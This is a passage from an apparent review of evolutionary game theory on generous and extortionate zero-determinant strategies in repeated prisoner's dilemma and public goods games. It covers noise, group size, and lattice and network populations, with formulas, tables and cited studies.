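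Errors speed up this part of the cycle because they give AllC an actual advantage. A generous player sometimes retaliates after a partner's slip, which can set off further retaliation, while an AllC player keeps cooperating. With a 1 per cent error rate, an AllC mutant among residents with a slope of 0.9 earns 1.95, while the residents earn 1.72. At a slope of 0.5, the figures are 1.96 and 1.93. In a large population, selection raises AllC's share to 96 per cent in the first case and 79 per cent in the second, both well above the share at which defectors can invade.

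A steady supply of defectors slows the cycle, because AllC loses far more to them than generous players do. With 1 per cent slips, defectors need to make up about 4 per cent of the population to cancel AllC's advantage over residents with a slope of 0.5, and about 20 per cent for residents with a slope of 0.9. This may partly explain the finding in the title of *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023). Simulations that assume extremely rare mutations run orders of magnitude faster, but they usually have no defectors to limit AllC.

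### The best slope in the cycle

A small model combines the two dangers. It has a population of 100, selection strength 1 and very rare mutations, and each mutant is equally likely to play AllC, AllD or one particular generous strategy. The takeover formula gives the share of time the population spends at the generous strategy in the long run.

| Slope of the generous strategy | No slips | 1 per cent slips |
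|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 90% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8% |

Without mistakes, less generosity is always better. When players make mistakes, the best slope lies between 0.7 and 0.8, where a higher slope means less generosity. At 0.9, the generous strategy replaces AllD 5.9 per cent of the time, but each AllC mutant has a 20 per cent chance of displacing it. At 0.5, that chance falls to 1.9 per cent, but the generous strategy replaces AllD only 0.16 per cent of the time, so it rarely returns after cooperation collapses.

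The best slope depends on the error rate, and moves back to roughly 0.85 with slips of 0.1 per cent. The percentages would change with the set of competitors. The model leaves out win-stay lose-shift, which exploits AllC after a slip and so blocks the route through unconditional cooperation. AllD takes up most of the remaining time in the column with slips, and would probably do less well against a wider range of strategies.

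### Which lines players can still enforce

Noise also limits which zero-determinant strategies a player can use. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) studied players who see only an unreliable signal of what the other did. A player can still enforce a linear relation between the two expected payoffs, but its baseline can no longer be the payoff for mutual defection.

To keep the baseline at P, the extortioner must never cooperate after a round in which both players defected. Either signal can follow such a round, so after defecting the extortioner would have to defect again whatever the signal. But the extortioner must also sometimes cooperate after defecting against a cooperator, which contradicts this. The baseline therefore has to rise above P, and an extortioner can then earn less than a co-player who defects.

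Raising the baseline also reduces what an extortioner earns against cooperators. With expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 3, moving the baseline from 1 to 1.5 lowers the extortioner's payoff against a full cooperator from 3.73 to 3.55 and raises the cooperator's from 1.91 to 2.18.

Hao and colleagues did not settle whether generous strategies are possible under noise, but their argument can be reversed to cover them. A player with a baseline at R must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, whatever the signal, and so can't respond to a defection. Strictly speaking, noise therefore rules out both extortionate and generous strategies, though lines close to them remain possible.

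With ε = 0.01 for these slips in the example game, an extortioner with an intended slope of 1/2 actually enforces a baseline of 0.07 and a slope of 0.48. A generous player with the same intended slope enforces a baseline of 1.93, also with a slope of 0.48. Tit-for-tat enforces a baseline of 1 and a slope of 0.96, the highest slope any strategy can reach. An actual slope of 0.9 requires a baseline between 0.39 and 1.61, whereas a slope of 0.5 allows any baseline from 0.07 to 1.93.

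The limits are almost the same if players misread moves 1 per cent of the time but carry out their own correctly. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) analyses this kind of error. Noise therefore restricts limited generosity and mild extortion most, since their slopes are close to 1. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern numerically. In one of their games, even low noise ruled out every extortion factor below 1.78, and harsher extortioners had a wider choice of baselines. Stronger noise narrowed that choice at every level of extortion, as well as the range of payoffs at which an equalizer could hold the co-player.

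Hidden losses can make exact control impossible. In *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2026) consider players who lose payoff when they act against their inner values, which the other player can't see. They prove that no zero-determinant strategy exists in this game, because the co-player's payoff depends partly on something unobservable. Under certain conditions a player can still enforce an inequality, for example by keeping the co-player's payoff below a chosen value or by always earning more than the co-player. A player can therefore guarantee an advantage without a fixed slope, although the existence proof requires the losses from the two kinds of inconsistency to differ by a large enough amount.

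### When the payoffs evolve too

The safe amount of forgiveness also depends on the benefit b and cost c of cooperation, which Stewart and Plotkin let mutate along with the strategies. They started from b = 3 and c = 1 and assumed that larger benefits come with larger costs, following b = 1.25c + 1.75. In a cooperative population, selection favours mutations that raise b − c, so both b and c grow. But b/c falls, which lowers 1 − c/b, the highest level of forgiveness that keeps out a lone defector. By the time c reaches 7, each player gets 3.5 from mutual cooperation instead of 2, but the limit on forgiveness has dropped from 2/3 to 1/3. In the simulations, defectors took over as the payoffs grew, and average payoffs often fell even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than before. This result depends on the assumed trade-off. Cooperation remains stable if the benefit can grow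 while the cost stays fixed, and if costs grow faster than benefits, populations evolve towards more cooperation for smaller rewards. When mutations also let exploited cooperators recover part of their loss, the game eventually stops being a prisoner's dilemma, and players take turns cooperating and defecting.

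## Games played in groups of more than two

In a group of more than two, a player who responds to a defection by cooperating less hurts everyone else equally, including those who cooperated, whereas in a two-player game this hurts only the defector. This makes generous strategies easier to exploit and extortionate ones harder to displace, even in very large populations.

### The public goods game

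The usual model is the public goods game. Each of n players contributes either an amount c or nothing. The total is multiplied by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all players receive an equal share whether or not they contributed. Each contribution raises the group's total payoff by (r − 1)c but lowers the contributor's own payoff by c(1 − r/n). If everyone contributes, each player earns (r − 1)c, and if nobody does, each earns 0. With two players this is a donation game, and r = 1.5 gives the same ratio of benefit to cost as the example game.

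In a group, a zero-determinant player enforces the relation

average payoff of the others − l = s × (own payoff − l).

In a larger group, a zero-determinant player controls only the average payoff of the other players, whose individual payoffs may differ. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* proves that zero-determinant strategies exist for groups of any size in every symmetric game where players prefer the others to cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, and mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Proportional tit-for-tat is one such strategy, with s = 1. It cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other players who cooperated in the last round. Its payoff always equals the others' average, although a defector in the group still earns more than an unconditional cooperator.

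### How unequal one player can make the payoffs

Since everyone receives the same share of the pot, payoffs differ only because some players contribute more than others. The most a player can do to get ahead is to contribute nothing. If j of the others contribute, this player earns rcj/n, and the others average cj/(n − 1) less than that. The ratio of their average to the defector's payoff is therefore always

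1 − n/((n − 1)r).

No extortioner can enforce a slope lower than that of AllD. In a pair, AllD's slope is negative, so extortioners can choose any slope between 0 and 1. Once r exceeds n/(n − 1), AllD's slope is positive and the extortion factor has a maximum. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014) showed that this maximum approaches r/(r − 1) as the group grows. With r = 2, an extortioner can take at most 3 times the others' average surplus in a group of four, 2.33 times in a group of eight and about twice in a very large group.

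Generous strategies have the same lower limit on their slope, with AllC at the end of the range. In large groups, AllD is therefore the most severe form of extortion and AllC the most extreme form of generosity. Pan and colleagues found that equalizers, which let one player fix the others' total payoff, exist only if n is at most 2r/(r − 1), which is four players when r = 2.

Several players can enforce more unequal payoffs by adopting the same zero-determinant strategy. If k allies each use slope s, the relation between their average payoff and that of the n − k outsiders has an effective slope, which satisfies

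1 − effective slope = (1 − s) × (n − 1)/(n − k).

Eight allies with a slope of 0.8 in a group of twenty enforce an effective slope of 0.68. According to *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extortion in a public goods game has no upper limit once the allies make up at least (r − 1)/r of the group, or half of it when r = 2. The paper shows that zero-determinant players can work together to control the others by agreeing on a strategy, although Pan and colleagues had concluded that they could not.

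In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their own payoff. Even a large alliance can't be arbitrarily extortionate in this game, and a generous strategy doesn't guarantee that its user earns less than the others.

### One threshold for generosity and for the baseline

When a mutant is rare, it usually finds itself in a group with n − 1 residents. The residents act as an alliance of n − 1 players, even though they have no agreement, and their effective slope towards the mutant is

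1 − (n − 1)(1 − s).

This follows directly from the relation that each resident enforces. Suppose that each resident earns y more than the baseline and the mutant earns m more. A resident's n − 1 partners are the mutant and n − 2 other residents, so their average surplus is [(n − 2)y + m]/(n − 1). Setting this equal to sy gives

m = [1 − (n − 1)(1 − s)] × y.

The effective slope is s in a pair and falls further below 1 in a larger group. This is because each resident accepts a gap between its own surplus and the average surplus of the other players. Since all residents have the same surplus, the whole gap goes to the mutant.

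For generous residents, the baseline is (r − 1)c, the highest average that a group can reach. A mutant who defects makes y negative. If the effective slope is positive, m is negative too, and the mutant earns less than residents earn in groups without mutants. If it is negative, the mutant earns more than they do. A generous strategy therefore resists a lone defector in a large population only if

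s > 1 − 1/(n − 1).

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* derives this condition for AllD, but the argument doesn't depend on what the mutant does. With r = 2, c = 1 and a slope of 0.8, generous players each earn 1 when they play only with each other. A lone defector earns 0.69 in a group of four, exactly 1 in a group of six and 1.20 in a group of eight.

Chen and colleagues reached the same threshold by asking how the baseline evolves when all players use zero-determinant strategies and mutations are small. As in two-player games, the slope is neutral. The baseline changes at the rate

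(1 − (n − 2)w)/(1 + w),

where w is their weight for the player's own surplus relative to the sum of everyone else's. The baseline rises if w is below 1/(n − 2) and falls if w is above it. Substituting w = 1/((n − 1)s) turns this rate into

[1 − (n − 1)(1 − s)]/[1 + (n − 1)s],

so its sign is the sign of the effective slope. A mutant that raises its baseline slightly raises every resident's payoff in its group by some amount y, and its own payoff changes by the effective slope times y. When the effective slope is negative, mutants gain by lowering their baseline instead.

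In a finite population, the residents' gains also matter because each resident shares a group with the mutant in a fraction (n − 1)/(N − 1) of its games. This raises the required slope by 1/(N − 1). For n = 2, the threshold is 1/(N − 1), which matches the pairwise result.

| Group size n | Threshold weight w | Threshold slope, large population | Threshold slope, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0 | 0.01 |
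| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The threshold does not depend on the multiplier r, so making cooperation more productive doesn't help a generous strategy resist the first defector. With a slope of 0.9, the baseline rises at a rate of 0.47 in pairs, 0.13 in groups of five and 0.01 in groups of ten, but falls in groups of twelve.

### Why severe extortion becomes stable

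In pairs, an extortioner needs a factor χ above N − 1 to earn more than a lone mutant. Using the effective slope removes this dependence on population size. Extortioners have a baseline of 0, and every contribution raises the group's total payoff, so y can't be negative. Therefore, if the effective slope is negative, a lone mutant earns 0 or less, whatever its strategy. The residents earn at least 0, so they never earn less than the mutant.

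An extortioner needs a factor of only 2 for this protection in groups of three, 1.33 in groups of five and 1.125 in groups of ten. Some feasible slope always lies beyond the threshold, because AllD has an effective slope of 1 − n/r, which is negative for every r below n. Beyond the threshold, selection on small mutations lowers the baseline to 0, so extortion is the stable outcome even in a large population.

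Tit-for-tat, which can replace extortioners of any severity in pairwise games, also spreads more slowly in larger groups. A player using proportional tit-for-tat earns the average of the others' payoffs. If everyone in the group uses it except for one extortioner, all payoffs must be equal, and the payoff relation that the extortioner enforces allows this only when they are all 0. Tit-for-tat players therefore earn something only in groups without extortioners. When they make up half of a large population, they meet only other tit-for-tat players in half of their pairwise games, but in just 0.2 per cent of their games in groups of ten.

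### When generosity loses its lead

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* tested the effect of group size by simulating AllD, AllC, proportional tit-for-tat, an extortioner and a generous strategy, the last two with a slope of 0.8. A population of 100 met in random groups, with r = 2, a selection strength of 10 and a mutation probability of 0.001. Generous players were the most common in groups of fewer than six. In larger groups, AllD and the extortioner took over, and in groups of eight the population consisted mainly of one or the other.

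A lone defector breaks even against this generous strategy in groups of six, but generous players struggle in smaller groups too. In a large population of only defectors and generous players, the generous players earn more than defectors only if they make up more than 29 per cent of the population in groups of three, 61 per cent in groups of four and 84 per cent in groups of five. In groups of six or more, they never earn more. Even in groups of four, generous players in the simulations needed extortioners or tit-for-tat players to displace the defectors first.

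The same paper also allowed mutants with any memory-one strategy. In a group of n players, such a strategy has 2n cooperation probabilities, one for each combination of the player's own move and the number of others who cooperated. With r = 2.4, a selection strength of 1 and ten million mutants per run, average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and fell sharply in large ones. Selection favoured the generous strategy only in small groups, while AllD and the extortioner did better as groups grew.

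*State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) introduced a faster way of calculating payoffs, which allowed Chen and colleagues to study groups of ten. The method tracks how many users of each strategy cooperated instead of which individuals did. When a group of ten contains two strategies, this reduces the number of possible states from 1,024 to at most 60. The 2021 paper also used the method to show that large groups hinder cooperation in both finite and infinite public goods games.

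In the first contest, a generous strategy with a slope of 0.91 competed against AllD, with a 0.1 per cent error rate. r increased with the group size, n, so that r/n was always 0.75. Generosity became dominant at a population size of 3 for pairs, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, AllD won at every population size from 10 to 1,000.

This last result is surprising at first, because 0.91 is above the threshold of 0.89. Selection does oppose the first defector, since a lone defector in a group of ten earns 6.29 while residents earn 6.5 among themselves. But in a large population, defectors have the advantage whenever generous players make up less than about 63 per cent.

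All four results can be predicted without simulation. When mutations are rare, the share of time the population spends in each strategy depends on how often that strategy replaces the other. In the imitation process, the ratio of the two takeover probabilities is the exponential of σ times the sum of one strategy's payoff leads over all stages of the takeover. The sign of that sum can be found by comparing the payoffs of a generous player and a defector with the same n − 1 partners, for each number of generous partners from 0 to n − 1. Let Δ be the total of these n differences (generous minus defector), divided by (r − 1)c. If Δ is positive, generosity dominates when N exceeds n/Δ. If Δ is zero or negative, AllD dominates at every population size.

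| Group size n | Δ at a slope of 0.91 | Generosity dominates from | Slope needed in a very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | N = 3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.74 | N = 5 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.43 | N = 12 | 0.81 |
| 10 | −0.04 | never | 0.914 |

These values ignore errors, but they match the population sizes that Chen and colleagues found. Generosity failed only narrowly in groups of ten, where the exact slope in the contest was 0.909 and the required slope was 0.914. A slope of 0.92 would dominate AllD in populations above about 230, and a slope of 0.95 in populations above about 34. Generosity can therefore still succeed in larger groups, but only within a much narrower range of slopes.

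The contest between extortioners and AllC mirrors this result. With a slope of 0.91, extortioners dominate AllC in populations of up to 2 for groups of two, up to 4 for groups of three and up to 11 for groups of five. For groups of ten, they dominate in populations of any size. Likewise, in the simulations, extortioners succeeded only in very small populations when groups were small, but at every population size when groups had ten members.

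### Does the evidence favour severe extortion and limited generosity?

Chen and colleagues conclude that limited generosity is an advantage and that "extortioners extorting more severely hold their ground more readily". Besides the contests with AllD and AllC, they rely on two tests with random memory-one strategies. The replacement test, which they also used for pairs, counts how many mutants a population withstands before one takes over. The other test introduces a single extortioner or generous player into each of 100,000 random populations and compares the average probability of takeover with 1/N.

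In groups of two, three and five, generous residents withstood more mutants than neutral residents would if the population was medium-sized or large. In groups of ten, they withstood fewer than neutral residents would. Extortioners in groups of ten exceeded the neutral benchmark at every population size. The invasion test gave broadly the same pattern. In both tests, the less generous strategy did better than the more generous one, and the harsher extortioner did better than the milder one.

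Each comparison used only two weights per group size, and the difference between them varied greatly. The table gives the slope for each weight and shows how often an extortioner with that slope cooperates when everyone else in the group always cooperates. When everyone else always defects, a generous player with the same slope cooperates as often as the extortioner defects against constant cooperators.

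| Group size n | Weights w | Slopes s | Effective slopes | Extortioners cooperate with full cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 and 5 | 0.91 and 0.20 | 0.91 and 0.20 | 95% and 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 and 1 | 0.91 and 0.50 | 0.82 and 0 | 88% and 29% |
| 5 | 0.275 and 0.3 | 0.91 and 0.83 | 0.64 and 0.33 | 74% and 52% |
| 10 | 0.122 and 0.13 | 0.91 and 0.85 | 0.20 and −0.31 | 41% and 2% |

Slopes of 0.91 and 0.85 would both count as mild in a pair, but in groups of ten they lie on opposite sides of the threshold and lead to very different behaviour. The lowest feasible slope in this game is 0.852, so the harsher extortioner is almost identical to AllD, and the more generous player is almost identical to AllC. The result for groups of ten therefore roughly means that defectors are harder to replace than conditional cooperators, and that unconditional cooperators are easier to replace. It provides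 little evidence about levels of extortion or generosity between these extremes.

The evidence for smaller groups is more informative because all four strategies still respond to what the others do. But comparing only two levels of extortion can't show whether harsher extortion always helps or whether an intermediate level would do best. Chen and colleagues varied the weight more finely in populations of 100, though only in contests with AllD and AllC. Generous strategies did better at low weights, and they succeeded over a narrower range of weights in larger groups.

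They also report that the range of weights favouring extortioners narrows in larger groups, and interpret this to mean that extortioners must then be less severe to survive. This seems to contradict their main conclusion, but the narrowing comes mostly from the limits on feasible weights. By the calculation above, these are the extortioners that dominate AllC in a population of 100:

| Group size n | Feasible weights | Weights that dominate AllC | Mildest successful slope |
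|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 to 1.50 | above 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.375 | above 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.111 to 0.130 | above 0.120 | 0.93 |

In each case, extortioners succeed from some minimum weight up to the highest weight the game allows. In larger groups this minimum corresponds to milder extortion, so mild extortioners succeed more easily. The range is narrow because harsher strategies don't exist, and these contests provide no evidence that being very severe is a disadvantage.

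Another limitation of the tests with random mutants is that they include fewer conditional cooperators as groups get larger. A conditional cooperator becomes more likely to cooperate as more of the others do. For a random memory-one strategy, the n probabilities of cooperating after the player has cooperated have a 1 in 2 chance of being in ascending order for pairs, 1 in 120 for groups of five and 1 in 3.6 million for groups of ten. A sample of 100,000 strategies will probably contain no consistent conditional cooperators in groups of ten. The tests may therefore understate how well generosity does among reciprocal players, who cooperate with generous ones.

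### Other ways to sustain cooperation in groups

Win-stay lose-shift does better in large groups than generous strategies do. In a group, it cooperates only after a round in which everyone made the same move, so a single defection stops all cooperation in the next round. With groups of fewer than five, the memory-one simulations in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* spent more than 20 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of strategies most similar to win-stay lose-shift. With groups of seven, they spent 12 per cent of the time there. Selection favoured win-stay lose-shift at every group size tested, but this did not prevent the fall in average payoffs.

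The paper also cites work showing that win-stay lose-shift remains successful if r grows in proportion to n, so that larger groups are more productive. Generous strategies benefit less from this growth. Chen and colleagues kept r/n constant, which raised the reward for full cooperation from 0.5 in pairs to 6.5 in groups of ten, but their generous strategy still lost to AllD in the larger groups.

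Longer memory might also help. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, characterised the cooperative strategies that resist every possible mutant in public goods games with any number of players and any length of memory. They found that cooperation evolves more easily when players remember more rounds, because more strategies can then stabilise it, especially in small groups.

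This benefit doesn't come from being able to enforce more payoff relations, at least in two-player games. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved that any relation a player can enforce with a long memory can also be enforced with a rule that uses only the opponent's last move and the player's own previous action probabilities. They also calculated how likely a further round must be for each relation to be enforceable. They didn't examine which of these strategies would spread in a population or how the answer would change in groups.

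A single player loses control in a large group, but alliances, rewards or punishments between individual members, and central institutions that enforce cooperation could all restore some of it. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* discusses all three but notes that each is costly, so the evolution of each would need its own explanation.

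## Populations where players meet only their neighbours

Extortioners earn only P from each other, so they do best when scattered among players with other strategies. Staying scattered is hard on a lattice or network, because strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour and players with the same strategy tend to end up side by side. This clustering helps cooperators, who earn R from each other.

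Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, calculated what this does to extortion. In their model each player occupies a site on a square lattice and plays its k = 4 nearest neighbours. At each step a random player dies, and one of the neighbours fills the site with a copy of itself. A neighbour's chance of doing so is proportional to exp(β × its total payoff), where β is the strength of selection. If a strategy makes up a share p of the population and selection is weak, a neighbour of one of its players uses the same strategy with probability

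p + (1 − p)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours, this is at least a third however rare the strategy is. In a large well-mixed population, it is just p.

Clustering changes the condition for replacement. In a large population on this lattice, weak selection favours the replacement of residents Y by a mutant X if

25s_xx + 23s_xy > 13s_yx + 35s_yy.

The corresponding weights in a large well-mixed population are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Payoffs between players with the same strategy therefore account for 62.5 per cent of the total weight on the lattice, compared with half in the well-mixed population.

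### Extortioners against unconditional cooperators

The lattice study uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. For an AllC mutant among extortioners, the left side of the condition exceeds the right by (20χ + 330)/(3χ + 2), which is positive for every χ, so no level of extortion stops unconditional cooperators from taking over. In a large well-mixed population with the same payoffs, χ ≥ 6 would be enough to stop them.

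For 100 players and β = 0.001, the chance that a single mutant takes over is

AllC replaces extortioners: (28χ + 34.5)/[900(3χ + 2)]

extortioners replace AllC: (28χ + 4.5)/[900(3χ + 2)].

If mutations are very rare, the extortioners' long-run share of the population is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

(28χ + 4.5)/(56χ + 39).

The extortioners' share is about 40 per cent at χ = 2 and approaches 50 per cent as χ grows, so harsher extortion helps them but never makes them the majority. Above χ = 13.5, selection favours each strategy replacing the other. This behaviour on the lattice corresponds to the stable mixture of the two strategies in a well-mixed population.

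The limit happens to be exactly one half with these payoffs and four neighbours. With k neighbours, extortioners outnumber AllC in the long run if they outscore AllC by more than (R − P)(k + 1)/(k − 1) when the two play each other. The difference in their scores is 10(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), which approaches 10/3 as χ grows, and the threshold for k = 4 is also 10/3.

| Neighbours | Extortioners outnumber AllC if χ is above |
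|---|---|
| 3 | never |
| 4 | never |
| 5 | 16 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| Large well-mixed population | 3.5 |

In the donation game, AllC beats extortioners at every χ if b/c is at least (k − 1)/2, but it beats AllD only if b/c is above k. In the example game with four neighbours, AllC therefore loses to AllD but beats extortioners at every χ.

### Adding an unbending strategy

Chen, Geng and colleagues then added an unbending strategy, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Their example always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player. It cooperates 52 per cent of the time after being exploited and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. This strategy and AllC each earn 3 against themselves and against each other, so selection is neutral between the two.

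With all three strategies present, the extortioners' long-run share is, with rounded coefficients,

(1/3) × (3.744χ³ − 0.565χ² − 1.423χ − 0.257)/(4.507χ³ + 1.208χ² − 2.481χ − 0.813).

The table shows this share and what an extortioner earns from each opponent. The last column gives the share if a second, separately labelled kind of AllC replaced the unbending strategy.

| χ | Earned from AllC | Earned from unbending player | Share against AllC alone | Share with unbending strategy | Share with two kinds of AllC |
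|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 34% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 3.50 | 1.99 | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.88 | 44% | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.84 | 47% | 27% | 31% |
| Limit | 4.33 | 1.82 | 50% | 28% | 33% |

As χ rises, an extortioner earns more against AllC but less against the unbending player. The extortioners' share still rises, because the unbending player's payoff also falls, from 3 to 1.08 at χ = 10. The two losses nearly cancel, so an extortioner's chance of taking over from unbending residents stays at about 0.7 per cent whatever χ is. Its chance of taking over from AllC rises from 0.7 to 1.04 per cent. Extortioners therefore gain mostly at the expense of AllC, while the unbending strategy keeps a share of 39 to 40 per cent.

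The extortioners' share never passes 28 per cent, below the third that a neutral strategy would have. But much of the drop from 50 per cent comes from having three strategies instead of two. Adding a second kind of AllC would by itself reduce the limit to 33 per cent, so only the last five or six points are due to unbending play.

### The jump at χ = 1

At χ = 1 the extortioner is tit-for-tat, everyone earns 3 from everyone else, and each of the three strategies has a share of one third. When χ is just above 1, the extortioners' share drops to 21 per cent. Their payoffs against the other two strategies barely change, but their payoff against each other falls from 3 to 1.

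The reason is that even a very mild extortioner occasionally defects after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after mutual defection. Two of them therefore end up defecting forever, and in an infinitely long game the earlier rounds don't affect the average payoff. At χ = 1.01, with the largest possible convergence factor, the first defection takes about 126 rounds on average. In much shorter games the share would probably fall gradually instead of abruptly.

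On this lattice, the mildest extortion is the least successful, and tit-for-tat does better than any level of extortion. These differences depend on the strength of selection. If β were ten times smaller, extortioners with χ = 2 would have a 49 per cent share against AllC instead of 40 per cent. Simulations on a 10 × 10 lattice agreed well with the formulas, but they used the same weak selection. The model also leaves out AllD, which would beat AllC on this lattice.

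### Copying a neighbour or trying an alternative

When defectors are present and selection is strong, the outcome depends on how players change strategy. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated cooperators, defectors and extortioners on square lattices and on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. They used the donation game with b − c = 1, so a larger b also means a higher cost of cooperating. Their main runs used χ = 1.5, and they also tested combinations of b and χ.

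Extortioners did badly under imitation, in which players tend to copy a random neighbour who earned more. If b was low enough for cooperators to survive among defectors, extortioners died out whatever the value of χ. If b was higher, cooperators died out first, leaving only defectors and extortioners, who all earned nothing. Most players were defectors by then, so universal defection was the most likely final state. The results were qualitatively the same under the death-birth rule.

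Under myopic best response, a player picks another strategy at random, works out what that strategy would earn against the current neighbours, and usually switches if it would earn more than the present one. Players can therefore adopt strategies that none of their neighbours use. Cooperators died out once b reached 1.09 in populations without extortioners, but when extortioners with χ = 1.5 were included, both survived up to b = 2.

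Szolnoki and Perc compare extortioners to a Trojan horse because, as in a well-mixed population, they can drift into an area of defectors and make cooperating worthwhile there. At b = 1.5 and χ = 1.5, a cooperator earns 0.73 from each extortionate neighbour and loses 0.5 to each defector, so cooperating is worthwhile once two of its four neighbours are extortioners, even if the other two are defectors. At χ = 5, three neighbours must be extortioners, and at χ = 10, all four must be. This fits Szolnoki and Perc's finding that cooperators survive at every b below 2 only if χ is not too large.

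If no one can defect, cooperators and extortioners settle into a checkerboard, where each player's neighbours are all of the other kind. The proportion of cooperators then stays high at every χ. Defectors break up this pattern because, with the same values of b and χ, an extortioner surrounded by four cooperators earns 4.36 but would earn 6 by defecting. Once it defects, its neighbours stop cooperating too, payoffs fall to zero, and extortioners can drift back in.

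In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), the same researchers added tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Under imitation on a square lattice, extortioners and unconditional cooperators disappeared. Win-stay lose-shift took over at low b. At high b, it coexisted with tit-for-tat and AllD in a cycle in which win-stay lose-shift displaces tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat displaces AllD, and AllD displaces win-stay lose-shift.

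Under best response, all five strategies coexisted once b was high enough, and on scale-free networks they coexisted at every b. The extortion factor χ had little effect, with a larger χ making extortioners slightly more common and tit-for-tat and AllC slightly rarer. Extortioners were a small part of this population because they could establish themselves only after defectors had replaced some of the win-stay lose-shift players.

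### Players who are easily satisfied

In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, Wu and Rong (2014) simulated a third rule, under which players switch to a random other strategy when their average payoff per neighbour is below an aspiration level A, without comparing strategies. They used a square lattice with b − c = 1 and χ = 1.5, and report that their main conclusions also hold at χ = 5.

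With only cooperators and defectors, moderate aspirations promoted cooperation if everyone updated at once, because dissatisfied defectors could switch to cooperation together. If players updated one at a time, moderate aspirations suppressed cooperation, because a single defector who switched was exploited by the others. With extortioners added, cooperation rose at moderate aspirations under both kinds of timing, and defectors sometimes died out. Cooperators were the most common type for A up to about 0.5 at b = 1.6, and up to about 0.3 at b = 1.9.

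Extortioners protect cooperators better here than under best response because a satisfied player doesn't look for a better strategy. An extortioner surrounded by cooperators could earn more by defecting, but it is satisfied and doesn't switch. The cooperators must be satisfied too, which limits how severe the extortion can be. A cooperator with only extortionate neighbours is satisfied if A is below (b + c)/(χb + c). At b = 1.6, this limit is 0.73 for χ = 1.5 and 0.26 for χ = 5. Harsher extortion should therefore support the checkerboard only at lower aspirations.

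### When harsher extortion helps cooperators

Imitation does not always eliminate extortioners. In *Extortion provides alternative routes to the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, Xu, Rong and colleagues (2017) had players copy a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The strategies were again AllC, AllD and an extortioner, with b − c = 1. On a square lattice at b = 1.4, χ ranged from 1 to 10.

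Cooperators died out when the extortion factor χ was below about 2.6. Above that, they became more common as χ rose, until the defectors were gone. Any further increase in χ reduced cooperation, so cooperation peaked at an intermediate χ. At χ = 5, cooperators survived at every b between 1 and 2.

To form a protective layer around cooperators, extortioners have to spread among them faster than defectors do. At b = 1.4, a defector earns 1.4 from a cooperator, while an extortioner earns 1.08 at χ = 1.5 and 1.22 at χ = 5. Once the layer is in place, the defectors outside it earn nothing, while the extortioners still earn something from the cooperators behind them, so the defectors copy the extortioners.

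This conflicts with the earlier claim that extortioners fail under imitation whatever the value of χ. The studies agree at χ = 1.5, the value Szolnoki and Perc used for the imitation results they plotted. Their rules also differ in how strongly players react to small differences in payoff. If a neighbour earns 0.2 more, a player copies it 98 per cent of the time under Szolnoki and Perc's rule, but less than 3 per cent of the time under the other rule at b = 1.4. This difference may explain the conflict, though neither study tested it. Xu and colleagues did find that the optimum persisted when players sometimes copied a less successful neighbour.

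On scale-free networks, the level of extortion mattered less. At b = 1.4, cooperators dominated for χ up to about 10, and defectors occasionally won above that. Extortioners often start out on the best-connected sites, but their neighbours copy them and stop contributing to their payoffs. A cooperator linked to several such extortioners can then earn more than any of them. If each extortioner has no other cooperating neighbour, this happens when the cooperator has more than χ extortionate neighbours, so milder extortioners are easier to displace.

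Well-connected players have an advantage partly because they play more games. *The emergence of cooperation-extortion alliance on scale-free networks with normalized payoff* (2018) reports that an intermediate extortion factor is again best for cooperators and extortioners when payoffs are normalized.

### How generous players can be on a network

No network study seems to compare several levels of generosity while keeping the baseline at R. Rong, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Proper aspiration level promotes generous behavior in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, varied the severity of extortion instead. In their simulations, extortioners led defectors to become generous, and more severe extortioners did so more effectively. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-one extortion and generosity on scale-free simplices* (2024) compares extortionate and generous strategies on networks that include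 group interactions. Both helped cooperators resist defectors, but extortion helped more.

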